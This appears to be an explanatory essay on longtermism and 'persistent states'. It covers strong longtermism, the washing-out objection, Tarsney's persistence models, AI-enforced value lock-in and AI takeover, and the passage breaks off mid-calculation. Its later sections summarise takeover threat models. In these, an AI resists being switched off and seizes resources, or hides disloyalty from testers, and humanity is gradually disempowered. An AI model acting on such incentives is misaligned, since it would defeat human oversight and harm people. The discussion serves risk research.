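# Which lasting states of civilisation, other than extinction, could make present action matter most

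## What a persistent state is and why it could matter so much

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that people today should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Civilisation has about 5,000 years of recorded history, and it could last for hundreds of thousands more years, or trillions if people's descendants settle other star systems. If a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, most of what is at stake lies in this future. But people today may be able to do little about it, because the foreseeable effects of most actions seem to fade within years or decades. Effects that fade give no reason to look millions of years ahead.

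Human extinction is the usual example of a lasting outcome, because an extinct species does not come back. The idea of a persistent state extends this to any broad condition of the world that, once it begins, has an extremely long expected duration. Philosophers have proposed several other candidates, including rule by AI systems, a dictatorship that never falls, a set of moral values that never changes, and suffering on a vast scale. Some candidates are good, such as a stable society that keeps its choices open. Any of them could matter as much as extinction if it would last long enough, differ enough in value from the alternative, and depend on what people do now.

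### The case for strong longtermism

Strong longtermism, a bolder claim than longtermism, is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of the most important decisions people make today. The philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give its best-known defence in *The case for strong longtermism*. They consider how a society or an individual should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person should choose. In these decisions, they claim, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future starts, say, 100 years after the decision. They assess benefits using what people know when they choose. For most of the paper, that means expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

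Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated malaria nets as their near-term benchmark for comparison. Handing out nets saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do soon, though they grant that more speculative spending, or spending on farm animals, might do better. To make their case, they need only one option with far-future benefits well above 0.025 lives per $100.

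How far above depends on how many people the future holds. Greaves and MacAskill run their calculations on three figures for the expected number of future lives. The most cautious, 10¹⁴, is what ten billion people per century on Earth would add up to over a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammalian species. The middle figure, 10¹⁸, corresponds to about one chance in a billion that biological humans fill the Solar System, and no chance of anything larger. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they regard even that as low, since a 0.01% chance of settling the whole Milky Way would contribute 10³² lives by itself. Their results for several kinds of spending, in expected lives per $100, are these:

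| Use of $100 | If 10²⁴ future lives | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (near-term lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Reducing risks from advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the AI row beats the nets in every column, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide the AI estimate. They assume at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI-driven catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. The asteroid figures have much better data behind them but fall far short of the nets on the cautious estimate. So a reader who refuses to count small chances of enormous populations has to rely on the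 AI numbers. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on how they handle very small probabilities. The calculation also assumes total utilitarianism, the view that value is the sum of everyone's welfare, but they think their argument can do without it.

They are also unsure whether the claim would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. That leaves room for dispute about how much strong longtermism demands. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view. They reach no firm conclusion on whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

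### The washing-out objection

Every number below the top row of the table depends on the benefit lasting. But the expected difference between acting and not acting may shrink so fast over time that the near-term effects dominate. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. If it held for every option open to a society, strong longtermism would be false.

The hypothesis concerns only expected effects, since actual effects do not wash out. Someone who crosses the road a minute later than planned may delay a driver, change which children that driver has, and so alter the population for ever. But nobody can tell in advance whether the altered population will be better or worse off, so the expected difference is close to zero. An expected effect lasts only if someone can predict whether it will make things better or worse.

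There are fair grounds for doubting that anyone can predict how their actions will affect the far future, and Tarsney collects several in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Political and economic experts forecast poorly, sometimes hardly better than chance, and their accuracy drops as the horizon lengthens. Complex systems can be so sensitive to their starting conditions that a tiny measurement error ruins any prediction. History also has few examples of people who foresaw the effects of their actions even a few centuries ahead. This evidence is not decisive, because the forecasting studies cover years or decades and there is no comparable record for millennia. But it does put the burden on longtermists to describe an effect that avoids these problems.

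### A region the world does not leave

Greaves and MacAskill propose a method for finding such effects. They treat each complete description of the world at an instant as a point in an enormous space of possibilities, and history as a path through that space. A persistent state is a region where, given how the universe works, the expected time before the world leaves is extremely long, wherever in the region it starts. Much can still change within the region. After human extinction, for example, the weather would still vary and other animals would still evolve, but the world would remain in the region "no humans".

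Persistent states give people a reason to act now only if several conditions hold. There must be at least two such states, and they must differ significantly in value. The world must not yet be in any of them, but it must have a chance of settling into one in the foreseeable future. And people must be able to do something now that changes the probability of ending up in a better one. When all these conditions hold, acting now has a lasting effect because the states persist.

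In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) illustrate persistent states with a golf ball that the wind blows around a putting green. While the ball is on the turf, its position keeps changing, and a small tap will soon make no predictable difference to where it is. If the ball drops into a hole, it stays there. A small tap that changes which hole it drops into therefore has a lasting effect.

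Extinction and survival are the standard example of two persistent states. Extinction is persistent because there is almost no chance that humanity would evolve a second time. Survival is less secure, but its expected duration is still vast on the figures above. If future lives are good on the whole, survival is much better than extinction, and people can make it more likely by tracking asteroids or preparing for pandemics.

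Taken literally, though, the example breaks the condition that the world has not yet reached the state, because humanity already exists. We can fix this by redefining the state as survival through the coming period of danger. Tarsney does something similar when he asks whether a civilisation still exists a thousand years from now. But the condition matters less than it seems to, because a society already in a good state can still lower the chance of being knocked out of it. The argument needs only that the outcome remains open and that someone can affect it.

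Greaves and MacAskill's September 2019 draft of the paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, called these states "attractor states" and described washing out as the most serious objection to their view. It defined an attractor state as one in which the world "tends to remain" for an extremely long time. The 2021 version instead requires the expected time to be extremely long, and because an expected time is an average, a small chance of a huge duration can raise it. A regime with a 99% chance of collapsing within a century and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years has an expected duration of about ten million years, so it would be a persistent state under the 2021 wording, even though the world would not tend to remain in it. The draft also required that the world be "fairly likely" to settle into one of the states soon, whereas the later version requires only that it might. Both changes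 let in more candidates and make the argument depend more on small probabilities. The paper is now a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

### Four tests for any candidate

Tarsney breaks the value of trying to bring about a state into four factors, which serve well as tests. Importance is how much better the state is at any given time than its complement, meaning everything else that could have been the case. Tractability is how much people can raise the probability that the world will be in the state. Persistence is how long the state would last. Complement persistence is how long the world would otherwise have stayed out of the state.

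A change can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be confident that it will still be there in a million years, and that it would not have been there otherwise. This change is tractable, and both the object's presence and its absence would last, but it has no value. People most often forget to test whether the alternative would also have lasted. If a campaign wins a just law that stands for ten thousand years, but another campaign would have won the same law thirty years later, the first campaign made only thirty years of difference.

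Tarsney thinks longtermist plans are most likely to fail at the two persistence tests. Simple estimates put the value of these plans many orders of magnitude above anything achievable in the near term, and ordinary pessimism about importance or tractability is not enough to offset that difference. Such pessimism would also count against near-term projects, which have to change the world too, whereas doubts about persistence count only against long-term ones.

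### A two-state calculation

A small model shows how the tests combine. Suppose the world is always in one of two states, and the better state is worth *d* more per year than the worse. The world moves from the better state to the worse at a yearly rate *a*, and from the worse to the better at a yearly rate *b*. Let *g* be the probability that the world is in the better state at a given time. Then *g* falls by *ag* per year through departures and rises by *b*(1 − *g*) through arrivals, so its rate of change is *b* − (*a* + *b*)*g*.

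Now compare two histories. In one of them somebody acts and so raises *g* at the start by an amount *p*. Subtracting one history's equation from the other's removes the lone *b*, and what remains is that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks at a rate of (*a* + *b*) times its own size. After *t* years the gap is *p* × e^(−(*a*+*b*)*t*). Multiply that by *d*, add it up over all future years, and the result is:

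expected gain = *p* × *d* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Tractability corresponds to *p*, importance to *d*, and the two persistence tests to the two rates, *a* and *b*. The action's effect lasts 1 ÷ (*a* + *b*) years on average. This is essentially Tarsney's steady state model. He uses a single rate, *r*, for all the events that would cancel the effect, whether they end the good state or bring it about anyway. He counts effects only for the first 500 million years, after which the Earth may be uninhabitable.

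The difference between starting in the better state and starting in the worse one can last no longer, on average, than the less durable state, because the rates of leaving the two states add. If the world leaves each state at a rate of one in a million per year, the difference lasts about 500,000 years on average. If the rate of leaving the worse state rises to one in a hundred, the difference lasts about 100 years. The better state is as durable as before, but a world that missed it would soon reach it anyway. In the long run, such a world spends 99.99% of its time in the better state whatever anyone does now, so its prospects are very good but give us little reason to act.

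Preventing extinction can also fail to make a lasting difference if survival is not durable. Tarsney thinks it safe to assume that the chance of a replacement civilisation appearing, from Earth or elsewhere, is no more than one in a million per year, so extinction is very durable. But suppose humanity continued to face a one-in-a-hundred chance of destruction every year, which he takes as a ceiling on the present risk. Preventing one catastrophe would then extend survival by about a century. Many longtermists believe survival will be more durable than this because they think the present is unusually dangerous and the risk will fall. Tarsney considers that plausible but speculative.

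How long a difference must last to beat the near-term benchmark varies enormously with the assumptions. Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health, which yields about 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of catastrophe. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and that $1 million buys its proportionate share of that increase, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He regards this figure as far too pessimistic. If civilisation stays on Earth and produces as much welfare each year as it does today, reducing the risk is the better option only when *r* is below about 1.2 in a hundred million, which means an average duration of some 80 million years. Even a permanent difference would be worth just six times the benchmark. If the $1 million instead cuts the risk by one in ten billion, and future civilisation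 holds a hundred times as much welfare, the threshold for *r* rises to 0.006 and a difference lasting 170 years is enough. If civilisation spreads through space, its value grows with the volume it occupies, and a duration of around 7,400 years is enough even under the pessimistic figure for the money.

So no fixed number of years makes a state persistent enough. The more people can influence a state, the less durable it needs to be, and one they can barely influence may be worthless as a candidate even if it lasts for ever.

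Nobody knows the true rates, and when we average over the possibilities, a very unlikely one can dominate the result. Suppose someone thinks a difference has a 99.9% chance of lasting 100 years and a 0.1% chance of lasting a million years. The expected duration is about 1,100 years, and roughly 1,000 of those come from the 0.1% chance. Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty in this way makes the case for longtermism more robust. It also exposes the case to the charge of fanaticism, which is letting tiny probabilities of extreme outcomes decide everything.

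### Neighbouring terms

Writers on the long-run future use several other terms that overlap with "persistent state", and the differences matter when it comes to judging candidates.

Path-dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Much of it is short-lived. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill looks for the kind that would answer the washing-out objection. The effect must be one that could easily not have occurred, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction.

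*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in as an event before which there is notable uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, and after which only a much smaller set of possibilities has any real chance. The paper argues that advanced AI would make extreme forms of lock-in technically feasible. Lock-in in this sense does not require that anything stay the same. In MacAskill's example, the United States and China compete to become the dominant world power. The winner's system of government might change beyond recognition in later centuries, yet the result could still have settled a good deal about where civilisation ends up. Conversely, if everyone had long known that the world was heading for a certain persistent state, its arrival would lock in nothing, since there was no uncertainty left to remove.

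Other definitions bring the two ideas closer together. Under one that *What is lock in* attributes to Stafforini and Vandermerwe, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time, which is close to a persistent state. MacAskill argues against a stricter definition that requires escape to be impossible, because it would exclude a ruler who could change course at any moment but never does, which he considers one of the central cases.

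A trajectory change is a lasting change in how well things go over the whole of the long-run future. EA Forum's *Trajectory change* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who described a trajectory as "a rough summary way the future will unfold over time", covering such things as wealth, technology and happiness. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents this as a curve whose height is the value of civilisation at each moment, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Moving the world from a worse persistent state to a better one raises the curve for as long as the difference lasts, so the value of doing so grows with the length of the future. The value of some other trajectory changes does not. If all progress came one year sooner and civilisation still ended at the same time, every later year would differ from what it would have been, but the total gain would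 be only the value of one year at the final level minus the value of one year at today's level, however long the future turned out to be. Tarsney also sets such speed-ups apart, because they don't put the world into any state that it wouldn't have reached anyway.

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of civilisation's potential for a good future. Ord, drawing on Nick Bostrom's work and his own, explains why such catastrophes are natural candidates for effects that do not wash out: they could happen in our own time, they would rule out recovery, and people acting together could prevent them. Unlike an existential catastrophe, a persistent state can be good, or bad without being drastically so. Suppose civilisation risked settling permanently into an arrangement that wasted a tenth of its value. Few people would call that an existential catastrophe, but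 by the formula above, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth as much as lowering the probability of an equally lasting extinction by a tenth of a percentage point.

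## What could keep a state in place for millions of years

A difference between two possible histories lasts only until some event cancels it. How rare such events must be depends on what civilisation does in the meantime, and Tarsney works this out for two cases. In the steady state model described above, humanity stays on Earth. In his cubic growth model, it keeps settling new star systems, so later years hold far more value than earlier ones.

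### How rare disruption must be

Both models use the earlier comparison between $1 million spent on reducing the risk of catastrophe and the same sum spent on public health, and both start counting a thousand years from now. If *r* is again the yearly rate of events that would cancel the benefit, the chance that none has happened by year *t* is e^(−*rt*).

The steady state model multiplies that chance by the value at stake and adds up the years:

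expected value = *p* × *v* × ∫ e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *p* is how much the money raises the probability of survival, and *v* is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth. Without the 500-million-year limit, the sum would be *pv* ÷ *r*, which matches the two-state formula above.

The cubic growth model adds a term for space:

expected value = *p* × ∫ (*v* + *u* × *n*(*st*)) × e^(−*rt*) d*t*

Settlement spreads in all directions at speed *s*, *n*(*x*) is the number of stars within *x* light years of Earth, and *u* is the yearly value of civilisation around each star. Tarsney sets the speed at a tenth of the speed of light and supposes that an average star supports 300 million people. The settled volume grows with the cube of time. Adding up *t*³ × e^(−*rt*) over all future years, where *r* is the yearly rate of disruption, gives 6 ÷ *r*⁴, so making disruption ten times rarer can multiply the value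 by about 10,000. In the steady state model, the same change multiplies the value by at most ten.

The results below use the same pessimistic inputs as before. They are multiples of what the same money achieves in public health, so spending on catastrophe achieves more wherever the figure is above 1.

| Cancelling events per year | Humanity stays on Earth | Humanity keeps settling space |
|---|---|---|
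| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Expressed as a rate, the 7,400-year threshold given earlier for a civilisation that settles space is about 0.000135 per year, compared with 0.000000012 for one that stays on Earth. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. This is well below the threshold for a civilisation that settles space, but about 80 times the threshold for one that stays on Earth.

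Tarsney then allows for uncertainty about which model is right. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity keeps settling space and, given that it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events happen only once in a million years, the combined probability is one in a million. The payoff in that case is 47 million times the benchmark, so this scenario alone makes the longtermist option 47 times better in expectation. Adding a small chance of faster settlement, and of vast computers around stars running happy simulated minds, raises the figure to 160 billion.

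The charge of fanaticism arises because the $1 million is very unlikely to make any difference to survival, and most of its value then depends on further unlikely assumptions. Tarsney thinks the scenarios that provide most of this value could have a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, though someone more optimistic about each input might put it at 10⁻⁸ or more. An anonymous reviewer of his paper suggested a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for some of the grander possibilities, but Tarsney considers that overconfident. He concludes that the case for longtermism survives if we maximise expected value, but otherwise may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but far from obvious.

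He also expects cancelling events to be more frequent for changes in institutions or values than for extinction, because people can more easily undo such changes, or make them later if they fail now. This is a problem for most of the alternatives to extinction, since a dictatorship or moral code would need protection that none has had before to last millions of years.

### How AI could preserve a set of values

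Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution would have to store its values accurately, get AI systems to act on them, keep those systems from drifting, and prevent anyone else from overthrowing it.

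Writing made it possible to pass on values over many generations, but readers can't put new questions to a text. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by modern technology. An institution could instead consult a stored mind about situations its founders never imagined. This mind might be an emulation of a human brain, or an AI system that had spent years questioning the founders about difficult cases.

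A stored mind is digital data, and spare copies protect digital data against random damage. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the computer uses the majority value. With three copies, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. With five, it is wrong about once in a hundred million. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies.

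A running computation needs more care, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Errors can be contained by splitting the work into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common answer. A computation with *w* operations has *w* chances to go wrong, so keeping the overall risk constant means reducing the risk per operation in proportion to 1 ÷ *w*. Each extra machine cuts that risk by a roughly constant factor, so the number of machines needs to grow only in proportion to log *w*. The total number of operations is therefore proportional to *w* log *w*, compared with *w* for an unprotected computation. Going from a million operations to a trillion roughly doubles the number of machines each operation needs.

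This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor hitting the data centre would cause many errors at once. So the institution would also keep copies of its data, software and equipment all over the world and replace any that it lost. Only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could then destroy it. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks the Sun and kills crops, but AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

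The AI systems must also have the goal of following the stored values. Ensuring this is called the alignment problem, and researchers have not solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think that stability requires solving only a relatively easy version. Human-level systems would be enough, their values would need to be only close to the founders', and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods. If nobody solves even this version, they expect AI systems with unintended goals to end up in charge, rather than a return to normal.

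Error correction does not prevent drift, which can happen even when every part of the machine is working properly. A system that acts in the world has to keep learning, and if its values are connected to the rest of its thinking, as people's seem to be, something it learns may change them. The proposed safeguard is to keep the original version and go back to it. For an important decision, the institution would start several fresh copies, show each the evidence in a different order, and have them compare conclusions. Fresh copies would also supervise systems that had been running for a long time, which would themselves be reset whenever their work allowed. MacAskill's essay for Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

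Finnveden and colleagues suggest some signs that could help the institution tell drift from learning. A system has probably drifted if its conclusions plainly contradict the original values, or if a fresh copy, given a fair summary of those conclusions, is confident that they break one of its absolute rules. It is also suspicious if copies reach different verdicts merely because they were given the arguments in a different order. An institution that couldn't resolve such a case might choose a safe option and keep its systems away from the argument in future. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy or halt technological progress altogether.

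The defence against outsiders rests on a large assumption, that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Its AI systems would then run the army, the power stations and everything else it needed, so people could not bring it down by striking or mutinying. It could also afford to watch everybody. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost around $10 an hour, and the price was likely to fall. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need to watch everybody. It might only have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it, or from leaving for parts of space it didn't control.

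They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid. They are less certain about alignment and drift, because they can't rule out every possible source of change, though they know of no convincing objection. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve that by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. But a stagnant civilisation on Earth never gains the value that space settlement would add, so this route ranks lowest on Tarsney's numbers.

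The 20% is the probability that such stability is feasible, and the probability that it will happen could be much lower. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how likely it is to happen. They grant that almost nobody may want to build an institution that its own founders couldn't later change. They also grant that most people might come to similar values after enough thought, which would make the long-run future depend less on who had power early on. As a reason to expect lock-in, they point out that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one.

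That last argument makes lock-in more likely but can weaken the case for acting now. As with extinction, preventing a permanent tyranny this year achieves much less if the same danger returns every year. For the difference to last, a free society must also become stable, or at least make such a tyranny much less likely.

### Why past regimes fell

Many rulers have wanted their regimes to last for ever, and Finnveden and colleagues ask whether the things that stopped them would still do so. Invasion ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. These pressures would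 disappear under a world government. They might also disappear if powers made firm agreements with each other, or if defence became much easier than attack. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies all three conditions as able in principle to stop competitive pressure.

Even rulers who survive their enemies eventually die, and their successors often have different ideas. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, he gives an 80% chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia. But Finnveden and colleagues report that the researcher Anders Sandberg's analysis of past rulers indicates that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's time in power.

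Sandberg's estimate is good evidence that immortality alone would not have made past dictatorships permanent. It is weaker evidence about a world in which the other dangers to a dictator had gone too. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance each year of being overthrown and a 4% chance of dying of old age. The dictator rules for about seven years on average, and ending ageing raises this to only ten. If loyal AI systems had already cut the risk of overthrow to 0.1%, ending ageing would raise the average from 24 years to 1,000. An average can also hide a few very long reigns. A commenter on Howard's *Forever Leaders* (2024), a short post on the forum LessWrong, argues that dictators differ from democratic leaders mainly in how much their time in office varies, and much less in its average length.

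New technology has changed what people value as well as who holds power. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This kind of disruption would end at technological maturity, when civilisation has invented every major technology. MacAskill expects it to decline before then, as there is less left to discover. Finnveden and colleagues add that a sufficiently dominant institution wouldn't need technological maturity to stay in power, because an invention would be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overtake it.

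Revolts usually succeed when soldiers or police join them or stand aside. A regime with aligned AI systems in those jobs would no longer depend on people being willing to shoot. People might still rebel without help from inside, but they would face overwhelming force. Of the four causes, revolt and death look the easiest for advanced AI to remove, while invasion depends on the number of powers and how they deal with one another.

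### How short-term power could become permanent

A ruler wouldn't need all of these protections from the start. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who are very likely to stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use those 20 to do the same for the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden and colleagues likewise point out that a group could spread the effort and resources needed for stability over time, develop the technology along the way, and put off deciding exactly which values to make permanent.

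The argument works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough. Seventeen periods, each twice as long as the one before, would take a regime from its first decade past a million years. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving them all would be about one in six. If the 10% risk of failure halved with every period, it would have about an 81% chance of never falling. Past dictators also tried to use their power to extend their rule, but they failed because death, war and revolt remained about as dangerous as before. A regime could therefore reach permanent rule gradually, but it would still need technology to remove those dangers.

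If MacAskill is right, the decisive moment could come well before anyone can build a stable institution. He suggests that the founders of the United States may turn out to have shaped the very long run. Their constitution has preserved recognisably liberal values for more than two centuries, and they would have had this effect if the United States developed superintelligence first and built those values into AI-enforced institutions.

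### Doubts about lasting stability

Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his argument that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove most sources of change, including ageing, natural disasters and a government's limited ability to see what its citizens are doing. Most governments today also keep changing things to improve people's lives, and technology could remove that motive by leaving little to improve. But it may not remove competition between societies, because however well a government controls its own population, another government can still attack it, and better technology helps the attacker too.

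Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end anyway. If AI sped up research enough, a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of progress, and whoever had it might take control of the whole Earth. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might prove easier to defend than to attack. He isn't confident in any of these. But he argues that continued competition could also make the future predictable, by filling the galaxy with whichever beings work hardest and fight best. The remaining possibility is that the world stays open, perhaps because people deliberately protect its openness. If events this century determine which of these futures comes about, he argues, the century matters enormously even if no government ever locks anything in.

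The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he objects that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it still changes and decays. He also doubts that any one power will take over the world, because he finds it implausible that a single AI system would suddenly race ahead of everyone else.

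The point about immortality is right, but Finnveden and colleagues don't rely on immortality alone. Firms and nations change partly because new people replace the old ones, and none of them can bring back its founders to check what their successors are doing. Reset copies are meant to make this possible. Hanson's doubt about a takeover is harder to answer, because the argument for stability assumes a dominant institution and doesn't show that one will arise. That doubt therefore counts against the likelihood of lock-in more than its feasibility. Hanson thinks that central powers could fix the world's values, and he worries that people might create such powers to hold back competition.

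Value drift remains a problem even with reset copies. A majority vote removes random mistakes, but copies of one mind share the same blind spots. A bad argument that exploits a shared flaw could persuade them all, in whatever order they heard the evidence. Testing could also miss a disloyal system, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge, because the system might behave well except when it meets an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. They propose examining the system's internal workings and supervising it closely whenever it meets something new. If that isn't enough, the institution can avoid new ideas. This might well work for a million years, but a civilisation that stopped developing too early would never leave Earth, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years.

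Aliens could end a stable regime even if it had dealt well with threats at home. Hanson expects competition from other civilisations in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues also think contact is probably billions of years away. The effect of contact would depend on whether either side could take territory from the other. A regime that ended in a billion years wouldn't have lasted for ever, as Hanson says, but it would have lasted over 100,000 times longer than Tarsney's model requires in the case where humanity settles space.

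Finally, no state of civilisation has lasted nearly this long, and constant change in the past may seem a reason to expect more. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that past change is compatible with future stability, but it gives no reason to think that civilisation is becoming more stable. MacAskill relies on the technologies already described to support that claim.

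Even a much better historical record could not settle whether an institution could last for millions of years. By the usual statistical rule, an institution that had survived all 5,000 years of recorded history could still, at 95% confidence, have a yearly risk of collapse as high as 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.0006. That is more than four times the highest rate at which, under Tarsney's cautious assumptions, his space-settling civilisation would justify longtermist spending. The case for million-year stability therefore has to come from understanding how an institution would work, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that they cannot identify every way its values might drift.

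## Rule by AI systems whose goals people did not choose

AI takeover is the loss of human control over civilisation to AI systems pursuing goals people did not intend. It is a natural candidate for a persistent state because the methods that could preserve a founder's values for millions of years would work just as well for unintended goals. Whatever its goals, an AI system can keep spare copies of itself, check running copies against an original and watch for rebellion.

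*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a description of this state from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard way of training AI systems on human feedback. In a takeover, Christiano says, AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Many people might die, but even if nobody did, people would no longer decide what happened next.

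Civilisation would probably continue under AI rule. Greaves and MacAskill point out that extra resources help with almost any goal, such as building temples, doing research or, in Nick Bostrom's toy example, making as many paperclips as possible. An AI system in charge would therefore have a reason to settle other stars and run an enormous workforce, perhaps made up almost entirely of other AI systems. This future could be as large and busy as one that people controlled.

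### Sudden takeover

The classic account comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). As Greaves and MacAskill summarise it, somebody builds an AI system about as capable as a person, the system designs a better version of itself, and repeating this process soon produces superintelligence. Whatever the system's goal, it will achieve it better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, so it has an incentive to take over the world and to kill people or permanently suppress them. Because it is far more capable than they are, it would probably succeed.

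On this account, an AI system could take control from people without hating them. A system whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would have reason to do so, because people might turn it off and because they use land and energy that could go into making paperclips.

It does require that developers fail to give the system the goals they wanted, and that the system get so far ahead that neither people nor other AI systems can check it. Hanson doubts that any single system would suddenly get that far ahead. If he is right, this route is less likely, but people could still lose control to many AI systems over a longer period.

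### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how such rule could come about without any AI system scheming to seize power. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Firms sell people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their labour.

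AI that did people's work better and more cheaply would remove the dependence on people that helps keep economies, governments and cultures serving them. Firms that insisted on human decision-makers would lose out to firms that didn't, and workers would stop learning skills they expected AI to replace. A government funded by AI profits would have less need to answer to its citizens than one funded by taxes, as is already true of states that live on oil revenue. Its automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. An ideology today needs enough living people to sustain it, which limits how much it can harm them, but AI systems could spread one without that limit.

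Some obvious remedies move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everybody an income, that would protect people's spending power but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to lobby against restrictions and shape public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

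Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but their share of economic power shrinks towards zero and most activity ends up serving purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot meet their basic needs. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival, but Kulveit and colleagues also consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose how resources are used.

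On this route, each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked, but nobody would have chosen the overall direction. Aligning individual systems would therefore not be enough to prevent this outcome.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out resistance. In his reading, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues include all make matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door, with people deciding whether to go through it. People's expectations also matter. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and a widespread belief that AI is about to displace everyone could set off political conflict long before AI does so. Jedlička thinks such conflict could redirect or reverse the trend.

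Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why resistance might fail, but they don't show that it must, and Jedlička is right that this makes the outcome less certain. His objection is weaker against the claim that disempowerment would last once it happened. Strikes and protests work while employers need workers and governments need soldiers. If people resist only after that has changed, refusing to work or fight may no longer give them any leverage. Relative disempowerment could probably be undone early on, when people still own most property and staff the army, so it becomes persistent only at some later point, which may be hard to notice.

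### What $1 billion might buy

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI, the only one that beat malaria nets on all three of their population figures, takes a few lines of arithmetic. Multiply the 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century by the 1% of catastrophes that $1 billion would avert:

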